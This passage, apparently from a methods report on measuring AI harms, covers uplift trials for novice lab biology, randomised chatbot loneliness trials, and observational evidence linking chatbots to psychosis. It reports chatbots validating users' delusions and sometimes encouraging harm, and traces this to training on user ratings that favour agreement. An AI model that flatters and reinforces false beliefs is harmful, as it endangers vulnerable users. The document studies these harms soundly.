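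The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. This is closer to the feared harm than success at any single step, but few novices get that far, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person progressed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that people vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe the number and type of mistakes at each stage. Such descriptions help explain how AI changes the work, but a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs an estimate of how large the effect is.

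Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, because no placebo exists, but the people who judge the results don't have to know. At Active Site, two couriers collected the finished work under code names and mixed the two groups' work together before assessment. This kind of blinding is impossible when participants rate themselves, as they do in a questionnaire about loneliness.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. They lowered the standard for success on one task after the laboratory work had ended, but they were still blind to the groups, so they couldn't have chosen a standard that favoured one of them.

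Dropouts can make randomised groups less comparable. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept them in their original groups. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The first comparison is more trustworthy because AI may have affected which kinds of people stayed, even though the groups lost similar numbers (13 and 12).

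### Why the Active Site result does not show safety

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

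The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. A smaller gap between rarer successes takes many more people. If *p₀* is the success rate without AI and *p₁* the rate with it, the number needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

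The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.176}{0.00436} \approx 320$$

The trial had less than a quarter of the required number of participants per group. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI improves success, which lowers the requirement to about 250 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 540 per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

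Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it is still probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 0.79, which depends on nine people.

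A modest gain on each task can also compound. Suppose a hypothetical project has three independent stages, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing the project then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, which is close to the doubling that this trial would probably have missed.

The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial makes a 27% success rate with AI very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates, which lies inside the confidence interval. In a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Such estimates also depend on many things besides uplift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters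 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial also tested only novices, who worked on separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. An experienced biologist might get more from the same models, or might not need them. But the models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so participants could get more help than the public can.

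The models date from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a project by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. People began one task by choosing materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Before the notebooks were checked, 56 of the 60 had seemed to choose correctly, which suggested that most of the failures came from the hands-on lab work.

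Wrong advice explains part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial would therefore probably find more uplift, though better advice doesn't guarantee more success. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so the current uplift for novices is unknown.

### Benchmark scores and practical help

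On computer-based tasks, novices got far more help from models of the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and problems. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

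The design is looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the shorter questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Another 47 people, who could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single long problem. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

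AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, which helps to explain the difference between the two studies. Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. A benchmark question contains everything a model needs, in an expert's wording, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did poorly on badly written questions, which novices often write. Bean and colleagues had found a similar gap in medicine, where benchmarks didn't predict the problems real users had.

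The hands-on part of the work also matters. Both groups in the Active Site study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo to a model. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, so telling people to use it more may not be enough.

Participants' opinions were a poor substitute for a control group. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Surveying only one group would have misled an assessor, and the direction of the error would have depended on which group was surveyed.

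### Two trials of chatbot users

Trials can also measure harm to the users themselves. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games such as Wordle.

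| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|
| People | 981 | 183 assigned, 155 analysed |
| Daily task | At least 5 minutes for 28 days | At least 10 minutes for 21 days |
| Groups | Nine: text, neutral voice or engaging voice, each with open, personal or non-personal topics | Two: Replika or word games |
| Group without a chatbot | No | Yes |

Fang and colleagues found small differences between the groups. People who used a voice version ended the month slightly less lonely than people who typed (regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

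These comparisons adjust for the time people spent chatting, which weakens the randomisation because the version they were given affected that time. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore compares different kinds of people, such as unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice at six minutes a day.

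The trial's most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned a time, and a person whose month is going badly may chat more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for something that happens in week two. A trial could test whether heavier use causes these outcomes by randomly assigning people to different amounts, for instance 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

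Loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT caused the drop. They suggest that holidays or the season might explain it.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two, but not after three. It is hard to say whether this is a harm, because chatting could have left people wanting more or encouraged them to seek out friends.

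With about 77 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) It would miss an effect half that size about seven times in ten. The result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect over three weeks at this level of use, but weak evidence against a small one, which could still matter across millions of users. The analysis also left out the 28 people who dropped out, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the word-game group. Because the two groups lost similar numbers, this probably didn't change the result much.

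### What each control condition can reveal

The two chatbot trials answered different questions because they compared the chatbot with different things.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | What AI adds to existing tools | Active Site |
| Another activity | The effect of chatting, compared with that activity | Replika and word games |
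| Another version of the system | The effect of a design choice | Text and voice in ChatGPT |
| An older model | What an upgrade adds | METR's pilot |
| Ordinary life or ordinary teaching | The whole effect of introducing the system | University tutor |

Word games are a good control for the effort of doing a daily task at a keyboard. But they would hide any loss of time with friends, one of the feared harms of chatbots, because ten minutes of Wordle takes up as much time as ten minutes with a chatbot. Comparing chatbot users with a group that carries on as usual would reveal that loss. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues that included such a comparison group. The people encouraged to use a chatbot grew more attached to it, but not dependent on it. However, a group that carries on as usual also lacks the daily task and the encouragement, so the chatbot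 may not be the cause of every difference.

People in control groups now often use AI on their own. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a review of trial registries by the Center for Global Development, warns that many trials may end up comparing the AI that researchers provide with the AI that the control group already uses. An assessor could then find no difference between the groups even if both are worse off than they would be without AI.

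An experiment can also compare people using different AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A company could use this design to track how quickly uplift is growing, but not to measure the total effect of AI, because nobody worked without it.

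Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, compared access to an AI tutor with ordinary teaching in a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a US university. In sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have replaced other study. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

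The finding isn't conclusive. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10% level. Students in the same section also share an instructor, so the sample of 2,379 provides less information than 2,379 unrelated students would. But the tutor was meant to help students learn, and an assessor who checked only whether its answers were correct would have missed a drop in their grades.

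### How many people an average can hide

A trial's average effect doesn't show how many people the system harmed. If 10% of people do badly with a system and 8% do badly without it, the difference is two percentage points, but the system could harm anywhere from 2% to 10% of people.

| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Do badly either way | 8% | 0% |
| Do badly only with the system (harmed) | 2% | 10% |
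| Do badly only without the system (helped) | 0% | 8% |
| Do well either way | 90% | 82% |

Both columns would produce the same trial result, but in the right-hand one the system harms one person in ten and rescues almost as many. In general, if *p₁* is the share who do badly with the system and *p₀* the share who do badly without it:

$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \ \le\ \text{share harmed} \ \le\ \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)$$

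A larger trial measures *p₁* and *p₀* more precisely, but it doesn't bring the two limits on the share harmed closer together. If 10% of people do badly in both groups, there is no average effect, but the share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore doesn't show that Replika left everyone unaffected, since some people may have become lonelier while others became less lonely.

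Information about people from before the trial can narrow the range and help the developer see whom to protect. Suppose that 20% of the people in the example were lonely at the start. Of those, 30% do badly with the system and 10% without it. Among everyone else, 5% do badly with it and 7.5% without it. The overall rates are still 10% and 8%, but the system must harm at least 20% of the lonely people. That is 4% of everyone, so the range shrinks to between 4% and 10%.

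Trials are rarely large enough to compare subgroups of users reliably. Guingrich and Graziano divided their chatbot users into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups thought Replika had affected their social lives. With groups that small, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. It is also safest to choose the groups in advance.

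Another approach is to test the same people with and without the system, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices. This works for a question that takes an hour, but not for loneliness or learning, because a month with a chatbot may still affect someone during the next month.

### Ethics, volunteers and models that go out of date

Researchers can't ethically assign people to use a system they expect to cause harm. They can run a trial while they don't know whether the system does more good than harm, if participants give informed consent and can leave without penalty, and an ethics board protects their interests. For example, researchers couldn't give an untested chatbot to people in a suicidal crisis to see how many get worse.

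A company can often test a protection instead. If half of an app's users get a reminder to take breaks and the other half get the current version, nobody is worse off, and the difference between the groups shows how much harm the reminder prevents. For dangerous skills, researchers use stand-in tasks, as Active Site did, though success at these is only a proxy for success at the real tasks. Publishing the results can also be risky, so Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity and national security experts consider the dangers, and the board approved publication.

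Trials can end before the harms people worry about have time to develop. Dependence on a companion chatbot might take a year to develop, but the two chatbot trials lasted three and four weeks. The easiest remedy is to contact participants again later. Four weeks after the Replika trial, chatbot users were less likely than word-game players to have continued after the trial ended. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 14 chatbot users (22%) had kept using Replika and 40 word-game players (62%) had kept playing.

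Companion chatbots might be more habit-forming for people who seek them out. Guingrich and Graziano recruited paid volunteers through a research website. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of people had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant chatted for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five. These trials provide little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot. They are also too small to detect very rare harms. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would most likely include no cases.

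Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates (81%), and half came from biological fields, so they may be more like curious students than determined attackers. Researchers can recruit from a system's existing users, or at least from the population they are worried about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, tasks and models a finding covers, and what further evidence would justify extending it. Stating this makes overclaiming easier to spot, though it doesn't make the sample more representative.

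Longer trials would also make it more likely that companies replace a model before anyone publishes the results. CGD found that planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. According to METR, companies launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was under way. Researchers can make it clear what they tested by keeping one version throughout, as the guidelines recommend. Adding new models as they appear, as Active Site did, is more realistic but makes it less clear what they tested.

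Several groups propose repeating trials instead of relying on one. METR's post suggests running a large uplift trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmark tests of each model in between, or running a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. IDinsight, which evaluates development programmes, recommends starting with a full trial, then comparing successive versions of the product with each other, and running another full trial when the product, its users or the world has changed enough.

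A six-month gap between trials is tolerable only if the company can still respond when a trial finds a problem. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

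## Finding causes in deployment data without an experiment

Psychosis and suicide are too rare to show up reliably in trials with a few hundred volunteers, so most of the evidence linking them to chatbots comes from people who used chatbots outside trials. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who started using ChatGPT intensively while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He went into a psychiatric ward, and seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

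The case is alarming, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused his mania. Mania often first appears at about his age, so he might have become ill that spring without a chatbot.

### What 185 reports can show

The largest collection of such accounts comes from The Human Line Project, a support group that gathered them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from King's College London, analysed 185 of them. People described their own experience in 95 accounts and someone else's in 90, usually a relative's or partner's. Two clinicians read each account and recorded the person's symptoms, what the chatbot did and what happened afterwards. A third clinician settled disagreements.

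The clinicians found delusions, meaning false beliefs that evidence doesn't shift, in 102 accounts (55%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people went to hospital, 31 lost a job and four died by suicide. The results depended heavily on who was reporting:

| Recorded in the account | People describing themselves | People describing someone else |
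|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight into the illness | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

People who are losing touch with reality may not notice it. Their relatives rarely see the conversations and may be more likely to report the most severe cases. Even the raters often disagreed about delusions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

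A case series like this has no comparison group. Everyone who filled in the form believed a chatbot had done harm, and the version for relatives included the question "What is the type of harm caused?" The 55% therefore doesn't measure a chatbot user's chance of becoming delusional. Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal that doesn't show how common the harm is or what caused it. Existing illness is an obvious alternative explanation, since 55% of the people who filled in the form about themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis. The relatives' form had no question about diagnoses.

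The accounts are more useful for deciding what to look for. The most common theme among people with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious (47 of 102), so a developer could test how its chatbot responds to that belief over a long conversation.

Case reports occasionally come close to proving a cause. Doctors identified the danger of thalidomide in 1961 from clusters of babies with limb defects that were otherwise extremely rare. Psychosis is much more common, so some chatbot users will develop it by coincidence.

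### How many people would become ill anyway

Incidence is the number of new cases in a period. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled earlier studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If they become ill at the usual rate, the number of new cases each year is:

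$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \approx 319{,}000$$

Almost 900 ChatGPT users a day would become psychotic even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This estimate is rough, because most of the studies were European and ChatGPT's users differ from the general population. But it means journalists could find thousands of people who became psychotic after using ChatGPT, whether or not it was dangerous.

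By the same calculation, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the incidence by 1%, about 3,200 more people would develop a psychotic disorder each year. A country with 100 million users would have 266 extra cases, compared with an expected 26,600. Chance alone would move the total by up to about 320 in either direction in most years.

Existing trends can also be larger than the effect being studied. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that the incidence of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023. That averages 1.8% a year, and nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A researcher who looked only at national totals could blame chatbots for a rise that began decades earlier, or miss thousands of cases that chatbots had caused.

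### Signs of distress are not effects

OpenAI has much better data on its own users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a prevalence, the share of people who have a condition at a given time. It doesn't show how many of them would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT. For every million users, 1,500 show signs of planning suicide. OpenAI would report the same figure whether 1,400 or 1,600 would have shown those signs without ChatGPT, although ChatGPT would have added 100 cases in the first scenario and prevented 100 in the second.

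The detection system also makes mistakes, which matter more when the condition is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in danger, and a system flags all of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 100 people who are in danger and about 1,000 who aren't. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives. Its figure also leaves out anyone planning suicide who doesn't mention it to ChatGPT.

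OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or 70 per 100,000. Jongsma and colleagues' incidence of psychosis works out at about 0.5 per 100,000 per week. The 140-fold difference doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on the risk of psychosis, because OpenAI counts everyone who shows signs that week, including people who have been ill for years, while Jongsma and colleagues count only new diagnoses.

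Hospital records have the opposite weakness, because they include only the cases that staff wrote down. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish search that found 38 patients with apparent harm among nearly 54,000. That share is about five times as large, but the Danish search also counted other harms, such as worsened eating disorders.

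Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years and the 0.01% is a share of messages.

### Confounding and the E-value

Suppose researchers find that people who use chatbots several times a day are twice as likely to develop psychosis as people who use them less often. The heavy users might already have been more prone to psychosis, which would make that tendency a confounder.

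In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave young American adults a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. Among those who had used chatbots, 22.0% of people with high scores used them several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

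These data give a rough idea of how misleading a simple comparison could be. About 47% of the heavy users had high scores, compared with 26% of the lighter users. Suppose that people with high scores develop psychosis ten times as often as everyone else, and that chatbots have no effect. If the rate for everyone else is 1, the average rates are:

$$\text{heavy users: } 0.47 \times 10 + 0.53 \times 1 = 5.2 \qquad \text{lighter users: } 0.26 \times 10 + 0.74 \times 1 = 3.3$$

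Heavy users would have about 1.6 times the risk of lighter users, even though the chatbots did nothing.

Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured. For those they haven't, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

A risk ratio of 2 gives 2 + √2, or 3.4. To explain away the whole result, a confounder that is equally strongly linked to heavy use and to psychosis would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with each. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. When a confounder is *a* times as common among heavy users and makes psychosis *b* times as likely, the most it can inflate the risk ratio is:

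$$\frac{a \times b}{a + b - 1}$$

When *a* and *b* are both 3.4, this comes to 2. In the example based on Buck and Maheux's survey, *a* is 1.8 and *b* is 10, so it is at most 1.7. That confounder could explain most, but not all, of a doubled risk.

It is also worth calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the risk ratio is 2 but the interval starts at 1.2, a confounder with a strength of only 1.7 could make the result compatible with no effect. A high E-value does not rule out errors other than confounding. For example, early psychosis may lead people to use chatbots more, or doctors may diagnose heavy users more readily because they have read about psychosis in chatbot users.

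### Building a comparison group

Several designs try to get closer to what an experiment would show. Each depends on an assumption that the data can't fully test.

| Design | What researchers compare | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cohort | Users and similar non-users over time | The matching covers everything that affects both use and outcome |
| Case-control | Past use by people who became ill and people who didn't | The people who didn't become ill show how common use was in the population the patients came from |
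| Difference-in-differences | Changes in a place that got the system and in one that didn't | Both places would have changed by the same amount without it |
| Staggered rollout | People who have just got the system and people still waiting for it | The timing of access is unrelated to how outcomes were already changing |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off | Nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the cut-off |

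Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined matching with difference-in-differences. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. They matched people by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given history would become a Replika user.

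After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the matched groups did. They also expressed more grief and focused more on other people. Whatever led them to Replika may have caused these differences. If someone signs up the week after a partner dies, for example, matching on last year's posts won't account for the death. A randomized trial found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, but it lasted only three weeks.

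A case-control study is more practical for rare illnesses. At the usual incidence, researchers would have to follow about 750,000 people for a year to observe 200 new cases of psychosis. They could instead start with 200 new patients at several hospitals and 800 similar people without psychosis. Suppose that 60 of the patients and 120 of the others had been heavy chatbot users. The odds ratio is:

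$$\frac{60/140}{120/680} = 2.4$$

For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. But a family looking for an explanation may remember a patient's chatbot use much better than a healthy person remembers their own. Records from the chatbot companies would largely solve this problem if the people involved agreed to share them.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above a cut-off automatically got extra help. Regression discontinuity could measure how much the help benefited them by comparing the later health of patients just above and just below the cut-off, who should be nearly identical. The result would apply only to patients near the cut-off, and it would be wrong if doctors could raise favoured patients' scores above it.

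### Before and after, with a comparison

The simplest way to study a launch is to compare outcomes before and after it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) shows how this comparison can mislead when outcomes were already improving. Outcomes may be better after the launch but worse than the earlier trend would have predicted, in which case the system may have done harm.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group. In this invented example, a company gives its chatbot a long-term memory in one region only:

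| Psychiatric emergencies per 100,000 people | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the new feature | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Region without it | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Difference | 10 | 13 | +3 |

If *Y* is the average outcome, the estimated effect is:

$$(Y_{\text{with, after}} - Y_{\text{with, before}}) - (Y_{\text{without, after}} - Y_{\text{without, before}}) = 8 - 5 = 3$$

The regions can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have changed in parallel without the feature. The result depends on whether "in parallel" means by the same number of emergencies or by the same percentage. Emergencies rose by 12.5% in the region without the feature. If they would also have risen by 12.5% in the other region without the feature, they would have reached 56.25 there, and the estimated effect falls from 3 to 1.75.

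A real example comes from the petition website Change.org, which introduced a tool that drafts petitions with AI. The United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia did in 2023. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this gap to estimate the effect of access:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
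|---|---|---|
| Words in the median petition | +53.6, from 110 | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056, from 0.240 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share that got a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Access made petitions about 50% longer and more similar to each other. Independent raters thought they were better written and more persuasive, but there is no sign that access helped them attract support.

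Corpus and colleagues estimated the effect of having access to the tool, because they couldn't reliably tell who had used it. They estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions in the countries with access, so the effect on an AI-written petition is probably larger. They also checked that Australia and the other countries had followed similar trends before the launch. That check can't rule out a disturbance during the eleven weeks, when Australia held a national referendum. They got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison, which makes an explanation specific to Australia less likely.

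When a rollout is staggered, researchers can repeat this kind of comparison as more people get access. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each software developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. It compares changes in output rather than levels because the levels already differed between users and non-users.

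A common mistake is to use people who already have the system as the comparison group. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) explains that this distorts the estimate when effects vary over time. Suppose a chatbot causes 2 extra emergencies per 100,000 people in its first year in any region and 5 in its second. When it reaches a new region, emergencies there rise by 2. In a region that got it a year earlier, they rise by 3 in the same period. Subtracting the earlier region's rise from the new region's gives −1, so a harmful chatbot appears to prevent emergencies. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the new region only with regions that don't have the chatbot yet.

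### Dose, timing and mechanism

Other evidence can make a causal explanation more or less believable. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested considering, among other things, whether the exposure came before the illness, whether illness increased with exposure, and whether there is a plausible mechanism.

In Østergaard's case, the intense use came before the delusions, which is consistent with the use causing them. But mania often builds gradually, and an energetic new obsession can be an early symptom, so the intense use may have been part of the illness. In Morrin and colleagues' study, most of the 86 accounts that gave a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April, which suggests a possible link. However, the support group's form opened in August, so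 recent cases may have been the most likely to be reported through it.

Vanderbilt staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a period that covers only 57% of the time studied. But ChatGPT also had far more users by then. Clinicians had probably become more likely to ask about it, which Aarhus University gives as a partial explanation for a similar rise in Denmark.

OpenAI could run a better test with its own data. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached people who hadn't chosen it, so their reasons for using ChatGPT shouldn't have changed that week. If signs of delusion rose among GPT-4o users but not among users of OpenAI's other models, the update would be the likely cause.

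Evidence about dose, meaning how much someone uses a chatbot, is harder to interpret because becoming ill can increase use. For example, a man who thinks he has discovered how to save Europe may talk to his chatbot more because of that belief. There is still reason to expect long conversations to be riskier, because safeguards may become less reliable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company is strengthening its safeguards so that they stay reliable in long conversations.

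The proposed mechanism is fairly well supported. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. A chatbot can therefore learn to agree with users, whose beliefs then become more extreme and shape its next answers. In simulated conversations modelled on reported cases, chatbots offered safety interventions in only about 40% of the turns that called for them. These tests show that chatbots can reinforce a delusion, but they don't measure how often real people become ill as a result.

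### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Researchers disagree about whether these cases are a new condition. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that recognising one would lead doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, and that agreed criteria would let health authorities count cases as they do for the side effects of drugs. They also see something new in these cases, because earlier technologies appeared in people's delusions but didn't contribute ideas to them. Still, they prefer "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis", because the shorter term implies that AI causes the psychosis, which nobody has established.

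Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the supposed condition is mostly "old wine in new bottles". People had grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions long before chatbots, and Nielsen and Osler don't think a new subject for delusions makes a new illness. They also object that an earlier definition by Yeung and colleagues is broad enough to include someone whose anxiety and insomnia get worse after using a chatbot. A broad definition can multiply the number of cases counted even if no one's health has changed.

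A chatbot that makes an existing illness worse has also done harm, so an assessor doesn't have to settle whether the condition is new. The Vanderbilt researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. This could mean that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, or that doctors ask more questions when they first meet a patient.

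There is reasonably strong evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions in people who are already ill or becoming ill, because the clinical records fit the mechanism. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker, and nobody has a credible estimate of how often either happens. The overall effect on people with mental illness is unknown, since the Danish records include patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

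### What a court has to decide

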